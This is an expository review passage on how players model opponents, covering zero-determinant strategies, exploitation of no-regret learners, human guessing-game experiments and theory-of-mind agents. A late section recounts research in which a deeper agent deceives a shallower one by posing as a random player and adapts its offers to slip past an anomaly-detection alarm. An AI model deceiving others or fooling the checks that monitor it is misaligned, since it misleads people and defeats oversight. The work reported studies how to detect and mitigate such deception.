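Adami and Hintze found the same weakness in evolving populations (*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, 2012). They tested a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points a round. Against a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one, it earns about 2.45 and so wins every match. But it holds copies of itself to 2, whereas two Pavlov players earn 3 each. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, the zero-determinant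 players average about 2.23 and the Pavlov players 2.5. Pavlov takes over from any starting mix. Extortionate players earn even less against each other, at 1 point each.

A zero-determinant player could avoid this by recognising other zero-determinant players and cooperating with them. Adami and Hintze found that such a player can be evolutionarily stable while it exploits others, although they expect the advantage to be short-lived because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. Modelling the other player does help here, because the population contains more than one kind of player.

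In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) also drew 1,000 random pairs of opponents with one-round rules and searched for the single one-round rule that scored best against each pair. Some of the winning rules were close to zero-determinant strategies, but many were not, so extortion was often not the best way to play. In 152 further trials, they let a player use the opponent's first two moves as well as the last round. This player never did worse than the best one-round rule and often did better.

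The longer-memory strategy never did worse because it could always ignore the extra information. Its improvement doesn't contradict Press and Dyson's theorem, which concerns one fixed opponent. When there are two possible opponents, the opening moves are a clue to which one the player is facing, and a rule that uses only the last round soon loses that clue. Glynatsi and Knight say a player has a theory of mind if it knows how its opponents behave and adapts to them. Bob meets that definition when he gives in to a fixed extortioner, but Press and Dyson reserve the term for a player who might refuse.

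### Limited players who gain

Ann does well because her rule is fixed. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study a more extreme mismatch, in which one player has unlimited reasoning power and the other must use a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that plays a set action in each state and changes state according to what the opponent does. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs two states. They mainly consider automata that can get from any state to any other, so the opponent can always undo an early mistake.

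The unlimited player provably has a strategy that does at least as well as any other against every one of these automata. The strategy is essentially to work out how the automaton behaves and then play a best response. This hurts the automaton in a zero-sum game, where it ends up with no more than it could have guaranteed itself. In matching pennies, for example, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, an automaton that can't randomise eventually loses almost every round.

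In other games the weaker player can have the advantage. It knows that the stronger player will learn its behaviour and adapt, so it can choose an automaton against which the stronger player does best by conceding. Gilboa and Samet call this "the tyranny of the weak".

*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) gives a one-round example. Two players each decide whether to factor a large number. Anyone who factors it gets 1. A player who leaves it to the other gets 3, but if neither factors it, both lose 10. Player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't factor the number, and player 2 has a quantum computer that can. Player 2 therefore has to factor it, and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 also had a quantum computer, there would be other equilibria in which player 1 got only 1. Seeman concludes that player 1 would refuse the better computer even if it were free.

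This compares the worst equilibrium before and after the upgrade, and player 1 can still earn 3 points afterwards. But Seeman also gives a game in which the loss is certain. At first, player 1's best action earns 3 once player 2 responds to it. A subsidy of 2 for player 1's other action makes it the better choice whatever player 2 does. Player 2 knows this and changes its action, so player 1 ends up with 0, including the subsidy. Seeman proves that this can't happen if the original game is constant-sum, meaning the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, as in a zero-sum game.

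A limited player can also be hard to learn. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe an automaton for the prisoner's dilemma that defects until the opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. With 21 states, the sequence can be 20 moves long, which allows about a million different sequences. For any strategy the opponent uses, some automaton of this kind and size will keep defecting for the first million or so rounds. The automaton is simple to describe, and an opponent who saw its design could exploit it at once.

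In matching pennies, by contrast, Fortnow and Whang prove that a player can learn to beat any finite automaton in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. The automaton can't withhold reward in this game, because the learner's best available payoff is the same whichever side of the coin the automaton shows. Every time the learner loses a round, it also finds out that its model was wrong. A player facing the lock may correctly predict constant defection for a million rounds without discovering the sequence of moves that would make the lock cooperate.

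### Playing against a program that learns

No-regret learning is a common way for a program to choose actions in a repeated game. The program adjusts its play so that, over a long game, its average payoff is almost as good as if it had always played the best single action. It doesn't have to represent the opponent as having goals. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a strategic player can gain from an opponent that learns this way.

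Deng and colleagues use the Stackelberg value as their benchmark, which is the most a player could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other best-respond. In Seeman's game this is 3, for a player who commits to not factoring. They prove that a strategic player can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, under a mild assumption about the learner's payoffs. The strategic player does this by playing nearly the same strategy every round. If one player never factors, the learner loses 10 whenever it doesn't factor either, and soon factors almost every time. The strategic player has to know the learner's payoffs to pick the right commitment, but doesn't have to predict the learner's individual moves.

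In constant-sum games the strategic player can't do any better than this, and the Stackelberg value is just the minimax value. The same limit applies in any game where the learner has only two actions. With three actions, a player who can predict the learner may be able to get more. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, where the strategic player's payoff comes first in each cell. (They use a small positive number where the table has 0.01.)

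| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The strategic player earns 2 only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the strategic player commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the strategic player gets −2.

Now suppose the learner nearly always picks the action that would have earned the most in total so far. The strategic player plays Top for 500 rounds. Left builds up a total of 5, Middle falls to −500 and Right stays at 0, so the learner plays Left. The strategic player then plays Bottom for another 500 rounds. Left's total falls below Right's after about six rounds, while Middle gains only 1 point a round and takes all 500 rounds to get back to 0. In between, the learner plays Right, and the strategic player collects 2 points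 a round, about 988 in total.

The learner meets its own standard throughout. It finishes with about −1 point, and no single action would have given it more than 0. But it would have earned nearly 500 points more if it had played Middle every time it played Right. An algorithm with "no swap regret" also keeps this kind of loss small, and Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can get more than the Stackelberg value from such a learner.

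Several popular algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, behave like the learner in the example. Their next move depends almost entirely on a running total of each action's payoffs, so anyone who knows the payoffs and the history can predict them. Deng and colleagues build on work by Mark Braverman and colleagues (2018), who found that a seller can design auctions that extract extra revenue from a buyer who bids with such an algorithm.

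The strategic player may not know the learner's payoffs, and then has to find the best commitment by experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example where the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially against a learner that chooses by running totals. So the more exploitable learner can be harder to learn about, perhaps because a long history makes it slow to react to anything new. The strategic player can also do worse when there are more learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) has an example with two learners in which the strategic player gets less than the Stackelberg value, because the learners' moves can become correlated with each other.

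### When it pays to be readable

One way to tell whether being readable could help a player is to ask if it would gain by announcing its strategy before the other player chooses. In a two-player zero-sum game it never would. At best it announces the equilibrium mix and loses nothing, and any other pattern that the opponent can read is a weakness. But in Seeman's game, announcing "I will not factor" is worth 3 points if the other player believes it. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2013) studies players who follow rules of thumb that their opponents can observe, and similarly relates the advantage of doing so to whether anyone could gain by playing first.

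The announcement has to be credible, and a limitation can make it credible. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives the example of a buyer at a bazaar who would pay up to $12,000 for a rug that the seller values at $2,000. Normally each side would hold out for a while, hoping that the other gives in. If the buyer openly takes a pill that makes them keep forgetting how the haggling has gone, and then always offers $4,000, there is an equilibrium in which the seller concedes, because waiting can't influence someone who won't remember it. The pill only helps the buyer if the seller knows about it.

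Commitment also fails unless the other player is more flexible and has something to gain by conceding. Two players who are both unable to factor the number lose 10 each, and an extortioner who meets tit-for-tat gets 1 point a round.

The complexity of the players' goals doesn't affect these results. Ann and Bob both want as many points as possible, and she gets twice as many because he adjusts to her and she doesn't adjust to him. A narrow optimizer could be in either position. A pricing program that never changes its rule while its customers adapt to it is in Ann's. One that keeps updating on its own past profits is closer to the learner that Deng and colleagues exploited, and a customer who understood how it updates might be able to get it to set bad prices.

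## Experiments on how people model their opponents

Economists have measured how well people predict each other in games where everyone competes for the same prize. Because the players' goals barely differ, any difference in how well they predict each other must come mostly from other factors, such as ability, experience or effort.

### Two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game described earlier, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and the target is two-thirds of the average. The guesses at successive levels are 50, 33, 22, 15, 10 and so on, falling below 1 after ten steps. They approach 0, the only equilibrium. If the highest guess were above 0, the target would be below it, and whoever made that guess would do better to go lower.

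In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds each. In four of the ten sessions, with 67 people in total, the target was two-thirds of the average. The winner of each round got 20 marks, about $13, and everyone else got nothing. After each round Nagel wrote all the numbers, the average and the target on a blackboard.

The first-round average was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the choices were near 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth fitted three or more steps of reasoning. The target was about 25, so the people who chose 22 were nearly right. A player can lose this game by reasoning too far ahead of everyone else, since the equilibrium choice of 0 would have missed by 25, while 33 missed by only 8.

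People could also reach 0 by elimination, without guessing what anyone will do. The target can never be above 67, so no sensible player chooses a higher number. If everyone knows this, nobody should go above 44, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 30, then 20, and on towards 0. Nagel found that most people's choices fitted the sequence that starts from 50 better than the one that starts from 100, so most seem to have begun with a rough model of the other players.

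The numbers fell with repetition, and by the fourth round the averages in the four sessions ranged from 3 to 17. Nagel argues that most of this drop doesn't reflect deeper reasoning. Assuming players start from the previous round's average instead of 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every round, though the share of choices at three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth.

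Nagel's preferred explanation is that players who guessed too high relative to the previous round's average guess lower relative to the next one, and players who guessed too low do the opposite. About 73% of non-winners' changes followed this rule. Players don't need to know what the others are thinking to follow it, so a group can approach the equilibrium without anyone getting better at modelling the rest.

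### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in the level-k model believes that everyone else is at level 2. This is odd, since someone who can imagine level 2 can presumably imagine levels 0 and 1 too. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

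f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps. A player who takes k steps knows the relative sizes of the groups that take fewer steps, but believes that nobody takes k or more. For each h below k, that player therefore expects a fraction f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k−1)) of the others to take h steps.

With τ = 1.5, for example, there are 1.5 times as many one-step players as zero-step players. A two-step player therefore thinks that 40% of the others are zero-step players, who average 50, and 60% are one-step players, who say 33. The two-step player expects an overall average of 40 and says 27. The table compares this with the level-k guesses.

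| Steps | Share of players when τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1% | 6.6 | 22.5 |

If people followed the level-k column in these proportions, the target would be about 20, and a level-5 player would miss it by more than 13. If they followed the cognitive hierarchy column, the target would be about 22.3, and the five-step player would almost hit it. So in the level-k model, extra steps of reasoning eventually make a player's beliefs about others less accurate. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each extra step makes those beliefs more accurate, but by less than the step before. In both models, players never expect to meet someone who reasons more steps than they do.

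Estimates of τ from 24 sets of guessing-game data have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a working figure for new games. They acknowledge that the level-k version fits the data about as well, but it makes implausible predictions in some games.

One of these is a game in which each player chooses whether to enter a market. Staying out pays a sure 0.5, while entering pays 1 if the market has room for everyone who entered and 0 if it doesn't. In experiments, the number who enter is surprisingly close to the number the market has room for, even when players can't communicate and have had no practice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that this result "looks like magic".

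The cognitive hierarchy model offers an explanation for why entry ends up fairly close to equilibrium even though nearly all players have mistaken beliefs about the others. Suppose a market has room for 30% of the players, and players reason an average of 1.5 steps (τ = 1.5). Zero-step players enter half the time. One-step players expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out. Two-step players expect only 20% to enter, so they go in. Players who reason further expect too many entrants, so they stay out. In total 36% enter, compared with 11% if the two-step players had stayed out. The model also predicts too many entrants when there is little room, and experimenters find the same.

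### Who reasons further

The estimates of τ differ a lot between groups. Camerer and colleagues report 1.0 for chief executives, 1.1 for 80-year-olds, 1.6 for American high school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3.0 for students at Caltech, a very selective science university, and 3.7 for game theorists. Some of these groups are small (there were only 20 chief executives), and they differ in training as well as ability.

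These figures must partly reflect how well people understand the rules, and not just how well they model other people. In the two-player version of the game, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. If one player says 0 and the other says 30, the target is 10 and 0 wins. Choosing 0 can never lose, so players don't need to model their opponent. Students at Pasadena City College, a community college, still averaged 54 in this version, while Caltech students averaged 22. The gap was no smaller than with three players, where the opponents' choices do matter and the averages were 48 and 22.

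Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, studied ability more directly. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a Raven test, in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern, and split each session into higher- and lower-scoring halves. The students then played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, knowing which half each member was in. The target was 70% of the average, and the winner of each round got $6.

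In the first round, ability made no detectable difference. The higher-scoring half of the students averaged 42.9 and the lower-scoring half 43.6. A gap appeared as they played, and in the last round, groups made up only of higher-scoring students averaged 4.3, while groups made up only of lower-scoring students averaged 8.2.

The mixed groups are more informative about prediction, because the two kinds of student chose similar numbers on average but the higher scorers earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds, against an average of $20. To win, a student had to be closer to a target that depended on what the others did next, so the higher scorers must have been better at judging where the group was heading. Gill and Prowse could reproduce the widening gap in earnings only with a model in which some players move up a level during the game. They estimate that 60% of the higher scorers in mixed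 groups moved up, compared with 28% of the lower scorers. They conjecture that losing money to abler opponents discouraged the lower scorers from learning.

A Raven score is only a loose human counterpart to compute, and thinking time is a closer one. Gill and Prowse describe an experiment by Marina Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman in which people had time to reconsider their guesses. As time passed, more able people lowered their guesses more than others did, so extra time seems to help more able people most.

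The evidence on narrow expertise is contradictory. Chess players spend years working backwards from future positions, which the centipede game also seems to require. In that game, two players take turns either ending the game or passing. Passing makes the total prize bigger, but whoever ends the game gets the larger share. Reasoning back from the last turn implies that the first player should end the game at once. According to Gill and Prowse, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that 69% of chess players at international tournaments did so, including every grandmaster. In a close replication by Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff, 4% did, and none of the grandmasters. Ending the game at once does not clearly show good prediction, because a player who expects the opponent to pass can earn more by passing too.

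### Social skill and reasoning in children

Adults who reason well may also understand people well, so a study that measures only one of these skills can't separate the two. Fe, Gill and Prowse (2020), in *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, measured both in 730 children aged 5 to 12 at five Spanish schools. Theirs is probably the human study that comes closest to testing social skill against reasoning power.

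To measure theory of mind, Fe and colleagues had the children listen to stories and answer questions about what the characters believed or wanted, including what one character thought about another's thoughts. To measure reasoning, they gave the children a Raven test. They compared each child's scores with those of others the same age. The correlation between the two scores was 0.28, so the tests largely measure different things.

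The children then played a game in which two partners each ask for 1 to 6 tokens and receive that number. A child who asks for exactly one token fewer than the partner gets 10 more. The obvious level-0 request is 6. A level-1 child asks for 5, a level-2 child for 4, and so on. The children played five times against unknown children from their school, without finding out the results.

Asking for 5 earned the most, 6.8 tokens on average, because 18% of requests were for 6. Asking for 6 earned 6.0 on average, and asking for 4 earned 5.9. So level 1 was the best reply to how these children played, and level 2 involved one step of reasoning too many.

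About 19% of requests were for 5. Children were 2.0 percentage points more likely to ask for 5 if they were a year older, 1.9 points if they scored one standard deviation higher in reasoning, and 1.7 points if they scored one standard deviation higher in theory of mind, though the last figure is significant only at the 10% level. When Fe and colleagues compared children above and below the median for their age, those with better theory of mind were 5 points more likely to ask for 5, and the statistical evidence was much stronger. Both skills seem to have a small and roughly equal influence in this game.

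In another game, one child, the allocator, divided ten larger tokens, and the other could then give one back. In one version the allocator could keep either 8 or 5, and in the other either 2 or 5. A child who receives 5 gets the same number in both versions, but in the first the allocator has given up 3 tokens to share equally, while in the second the equal split was the greedier option. Older children and those with better theory of mind were more likely to take account of the allocator's other option when deciding whether to give a token back, but reasoning ability made no difference.

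These results are consistent with social skill and reasoning helping with different parts of a task. Working out the best request takes some arithmetic as well as a guess about the partner, whereas the sharing game involves almost no arithmetic and depends on seeing why someone made a choice. If so, whether social skill or reasoning matters more depends on which part of the task is hard.

Fe and colleagues measured theory of mind but didn't train it, so their experiment can't show that social experience makes children better at these games. There is some evidence that experience improves theory of mind. They cite a review of nearly fifty experiments in which training generally improved it in children. In separate data on thousands of English children, they found that higher spending on primary schools improved theory of mind, mainly among better-off pupils, but didn't improve reasoning ability.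 An experiment is still needed that trains some of the children and then has all of them play.

### Playing down to an opponent

A person who says 33 in the guessing game may be unable to think any further, or may see the whole sequence down to 0 but expect everyone else to choose at random, and their answer alone doesn't show which.

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) tested whether people's level of reasoning depends on whom they think they are playing. According to Gill and Prowse's summary, undergraduates new to the game played at higher levels on average when their opponents were graduate students with some experience of it, so the undergraduates could evidently reason further than they otherwise did. In *Endogenous Cognitive Types*, Potamites and Schotter (2007) found that some kinds of public advice also changed the distribution of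 levels.

Not everyone adjusts to their opponent's ability. Gill and Prowse found that higher-scoring students played about 0.2 of a level higher when they faced more high-scoring opponents, while lower-scoring students did not respond. The Spanish children above the median age of about eight were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to ask for 4 tokens when they knew their opponent had scored above average on the Raven test. Younger children showed no clear change.

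In the model from *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014), how a person plays depends on both how far they can reason and how far they think their opponent can. Each further step of reasoning takes mental effort, which depends on the person, and brings a benefit, which depends on the payoffs. The person stops when the next step isn't worth the effort. Someone who can manage four steps but thinks the opponent can manage only one will play at level 2, but might play at level 4 against an expert. In this model, the level at which a person plays is therefore only a lower bound on how far they can reason.

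The model implies that people should think harder when more money is at stake. Camerer and colleagues found weak evidence of this in a version of the game whose equilibrium is 72. Their estimate of τ was at least twice as high when the stakes were $4 per person per round as when they were $1. But only 14 people played for the higher stakes, and the plausible ranges for the two estimates overlap.

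Levels also vary with the game. In the data that Camerer and colleagues analysed, the typical estimated level was about 0.7 for market entry and about 1.9 for some games with a small table of payoffs. It was close to 0 in guessing games where the target was 1.1 or 1.3 times the average, because people didn't realise that they should choose very large numbers. Different people played these games, so the comparison can't show how much any one person's level changes. But a level estimated from one game is a poor basis for predicting how people will play a very different one.

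### Players who want something else

In nearly all of these experiments, the players' goal is to win a small prize. Ability, experience, stakes and opponents vary, but the length of the goal's description hardly changes. The experiments therefore show that people with equally simple goals can differ greatly in how well they predict each other, but they don't show whether a difference in goal complexity would widen the gap.

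A few players may have had another goal. In Gill and Prowse's experiment, 106 of the 7,800 choices were 100, which can win only if all three players choose it. No level of reasoning explains these choices, so Gill and Prowse had to give them a separate probability in their model. They cite an earlier suggestion that these players were frustrated, or were trying to raise the average by themselves. In some groups, high choices seemed to disrupt everyone's progress towards 0.

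Nagel saw something similar in sessions where the target was four-thirds of the average and 100 was the best answer after the first round. Some people who chose other numbers wrote that they were trying to pull the average down, or that a shared prize was too small to bother with.

An opponent who assumes that everyone wants to win will be wrong about players who want to spoil the game, however many steps of reasoning the opponent uses. This is weak support for the idea that goals matter, since nobody measured the players' motives. Wanting to spoil the game also takes no longer to describe than wanting to win it, so these players would be hard to predict because the others didn't expect their goal, not because it was complex.

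## Experiments with artificial agents whose goals and depth are set

A programmer sets an artificial agent's goal and the number of steps it reasons ahead, and can change one while keeping the other fixed. With people, an experimenter can't directly observe how many steps of reasoning they took or whether they were trying to win.

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) built agents that differ only in how fast they learn and in their order of theory of mind. A zero-order agent predicts an opponent from the opponent's past moves, and can't represent the opponent as wanting anything. A first-order agent can also put itself in the opponent's place, assuming the opponent is a zero-order agent that wants to win. A second-order agent can treat the opponent as a first-order agent, and so on up to the fourth order. All the agents have the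 same goal, to score as many points as possible.

The agents played four zero-sum games:

- Rock-paper-scissors.
- An "elemental" version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other.
- Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, which also has five moves, but each loses to two others.
- Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round for five rounds. The higher token wins the round.

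Random play breaks even on average in all four games, so an agent has to predict its opponent to do better.

### One round at each order

The following round of rock-paper-scissors adapts an example from de Weerd and colleagues. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Going by recent rounds, the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. The agent has been playing rock 40% of the time, paper 50% and scissors 10%.

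A zero-order agent expects the opponent to keep playing as before. Rock would then earn −0.1 on average, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2, so the agent plays paper.

A first-order agent considers its own record from the opponent's point of view. Against that record, rock would earn the opponent −0.4, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1. The agent therefore expects the opponent to play paper, and plays scissors to beat it.

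A second-order agent considers that the opponent may be reasoning in the same way. Such an opponent would see that paper is the best reply to its own past moves, expect the agent to play paper, and play scissors, so the agent plays rock.

The three orders lead to three different moves, and the agent has to decide which to use. It starts with no confidence in any order above zero. After each round, it raises its confidence in an order that predicted the opponent's move and lowers it in one that didn't, but it gives a higher order credit only when the first-order prediction, or any in between, was wrong. The agent uses its confidence to weight the predictions. If it is 90% confident in a first-order prediction of paper, and paper makes up 30% of the opponent's record, it puts the chance of paper at 93% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). A second-order agent can therefore learn to play like a first-order agent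 against a zero-order opponent.

### Why the gains run out

De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent against an opponent one order lower, at every combination of learning speeds. An agent's learning speed, from 0 to 1, is the weight it gives to the latest round. In rock-paper-scissors, they averaged the results of 500 matches of 20 rounds for each combination.

First-order agents beat zero-order opponents whenever their learning speed was above 0.1. When both sides learned fast, first-order agents won almost every round, because a fast-learning zero-order agent expects its opponent to repeat its last move, so its reply is easy to predict. Second-order agents beat first-order ones nearly as clearly. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones and sometimes lost to them. Fourth-order agents beat third-order ones only if they learned faster.

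Third-order agents may gain little in rock-paper-scissors because the game has too few moves. The three lower orders of reasoning can already lead to three different moves, so a third order cannot add a new one. The elemental game tested this explanation with five moves, and third-order agents still gained little. They also gained little in Limited Bidding, even though it requires planning over several rounds.

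The better explanation is that a second-order agent becomes erratic, and so hard to model, when it plays a third-order agent. Both start at order zero and move up together as first-order predictions succeed, until both play as second-order agents. The second-order agent's predictions then all fail, so it loses confidence in them and drops back towards order zero. When the third-order agent adjusts to exploit this, the second-order agent can predict it again and moves back up, so it switches constantly between orders.

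Predictability also matters in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where two different moves beat any given move. An agent that knows what its opponent expects may still not know which of two equally good replies the opponent will choose. First-order agents gained less in this game than in the others, and second-order agents that learned slowly lost to first-order opponents.

Apart from differences in learning speed, these agents' opponents reasoned in the way the agents assumed, an advantage that people rarely have. In further simulations of rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to benefit more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from theory of mind, though in Limited Bidding theory of mind had benefits that memory could not provide.

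### Posing as a simpler agent

A deeper agent can also deceive a shallower one through its actions. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies this with agents that hold nested beliefs. At depth −1, an agent models nobody and treats other agents' actions as part of its surroundings. At depth 0, it models others as depth −1 agents and works out what they want. At depth 1, it models others as depth 0 agents, including their beliefs about it.

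Agents of this kind can represent only opponents shallower than themselves. If a depth 1 agent tried to model another depth 1 agent, its model would have to contain the other's model of the first agent, which would contain a model of the other, and so on without end. A finite agent has to stop somewhere, so the opponent in its model always has fewer layers than the agent itself. Equilibrium theory avoids this problem by assuming that everyone already knows everyone's strategy. A shallow agent can also avoid it by counting how often a deeper agent makes each move, as de Weerd's zero-order agents do, but it can't represent the deeper agent's reasons.

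Alon and colleagues had their agents play the ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of 1 unit of money, in steps of a tenth, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver has depth 0 and knows of three kinds of sender, all of depth −1. One makes random offers. The other two are greedy and gain from a deal only if they keep more than a threshold, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other.

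The receiver handles these senders well. It can recognize a greedy sender by an opening offer near zero, and it refuses until the offers stop improving. Refusing a random sender can't improve its offers, so the receiver accepts any offer.

A depth 1 sender can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a shallow greedy sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts the offer. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so a run of low offers is as likely as any other particular sequence, and the receiver continues to believe for the whole game that the sender is random. The depth 1 sender keeps about 40% more than the receiver expects if its threshold is 0.1, and about 70% more if it is 0.5.

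The deep sender has the same utility function as a shallow sender with the same threshold, but the receiver identifies the shallow one after a few offers and never identifies the deep one. The complexity of the goal can't explain that result. However, the senders differ in more than depth, because the deep one plans for the whole game while the shallow one considers only its next payoff.

### Noticing that a model has failed

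Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver a way to detect that something is wrong without working out what. In each round, the receiver simulates what every kind of sender it has a model of would have done, then makes two checks. It checks whether the actual offers look typical by compressing the record of offers with gzip, a file-compression program, and comparing the result with compressed records from the simulations. A long run of the same low offer compresses much further than random offers do. The receiver also checks whether its total earnings are within the range it would expect.

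If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out all three kinds, it stops acting on its beliefs and refuses every further offer, which leaves both sides worse off.

The deep sender knows about the alarm and can simulate that too. It still poses as a random sender, but must now vary its offers and let the receiver earn roughly what it would from a random sender. In the main comparison, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The threat works because the sender models the receiver well enough to foresee its refusals, and would otherwise have no reason to change its offers. As with Gilboa and Samet's limited players, the weaker side gains from a stubborn rule that the stronger side can foresee.

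With strict settings, however, the alarm often goes off against a sender that really is random. The receiver then loses money by refusing, because a random sender doesn't respond to refusals. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half even against a deceptive sender. None of the 25 combinations that Alon and colleagues tried was best against all the senders. The alarm also can't distinguish deception from a harmless error in the receiver's assumptions, and the researchers suggest that a similar fault could produce something like paranoia in people.

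In a second, zero-sum game, the player who is one step deeper has the advantage. One of two payoff tables applies for 12 rounds. The row player may know which one, but the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. A depth 1 row player opens with a misleading move, and a depth 0 column player then picks a column that loses it 4 points. A depth 2 column player expects the trick, works out the true table and gains 2 points a round. If the row player has the alarm, it detects that its opponent is behaving strangely and switches to minimax play, and both players score 0.

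### Inferring motives and beliefs

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, is an early example of training a network to be the observer. The network was trained on the movements of simple agents in small grid worlds, and learned to predict what a new agent would do from a little of its past behaviour. It could also predict that an agent with limited sight would act on a false belief after something changed out of the agent's view. The researchers had programmed or trained the agents themselves, so they could check the network's predictions against the truth.

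In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) tested which parts of an agent's character an observer can infer. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, play characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed) and one of nine belief systems, giving 36 profiles. The belief systems come from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons and combine a moral stance (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic).

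In the final version, the dungeon was a grid of 100 rooms. Most rooms held a moral dilemma, such as an official offering the character corrupt power, and some held objects that tested the character's motive. For example, a heavy golden idol appeals to a character who wants wealth but slows down one who wants speed. Starace and Soule kept only games in which the model earned at least 70% of the available points for staying in character, which left 17,400 games and over 1.5 million behaviour sequences. They used 10,338 of these games to train and test programs that inferred the profile.

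| | Motive | Belief system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 25% | 11% |
| Accuracy of the best program | 98–100% | 34% |
| Information needed | 2.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Information recovered | 1.95 bits (97%) | 0.52 bits (16.3%) |

The kind of network made some difference for belief systems. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, never got above 24%, and making them larger didn't help. The 34% came from a transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

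### Whether a motive is a simple goal

One possible reading of this is that simple goals are easy to infer and complex ones hard, and the instructions given to Llama partly support it. They defined each motive in a few short sentences (for wealth, "If it has value, you must have it"), but for the belief system they named the alignment and referred to the game's rulebook, which explains the name at much greater length.

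An observer who knows the nine possible belief systems needs only 1.17 more bits to identify a character's belief system than to identify its motive. A game with dozens of decisions should easily provide that much information if each decision reveals even a little. Starace and Soule tried to provide more evidence by raising the share of rooms with moral dilemmas from 30% to 81% and having the characters ask questions about their surroundings. The accuracy of their recurrent network rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%.

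Overlap between the belief systems is a more likely cause. A lawful good character helps a stranger out of duty, a neutral good one out of compassion, and a lawful neutral one because the rules require it. The scoring system sometimes gives neighbouring belief systems the same points for the same action, so in such an encounter two characters could both play their parts perfectly and act identically. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which several goals fit the same behaviour.

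The differences among the belief systems suggest the same cause. The best program identified 59.4% of chaotic evil characters but only 23.2% of lawful neutral ones, and chaotic evil is not obviously the shorter description. Starace and Soule argue that betrayal and theft are distinctive, while many kinds of character help others.

They also acknowledge that Llama's safety training may have affected how it played evil characters. In one of their examples, a prison warden offers to make a chaotic evil character his deputy, with power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports the abuse to higher authorities. The scoring system rated this response 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. If that is typical, the program may have learned what Llama does when told to be evil, which could be quite different from what an evil agent would do.

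Starace and Soule also tested their programs, without retraining them, on games played by three models other than the original Llama. The near-perfect accuracy on motives fell to 59% for Qwen2.5-7B, 60% for Mistral-7B and 64% for Llama 3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family as the original. The programs still recognised nearly every character who wanted wealth, but at most 21% of those who wanted safety. Accuracy on belief systems fell to between 11% and 22%, and the transformer classed 99% of the larger Llama's characters as lawful good. The larger Llama seemed to play its characters just as faithfully as the original, but its questions, which were part of the programs' input, were about 40 words long, compared with about 14 for the original.

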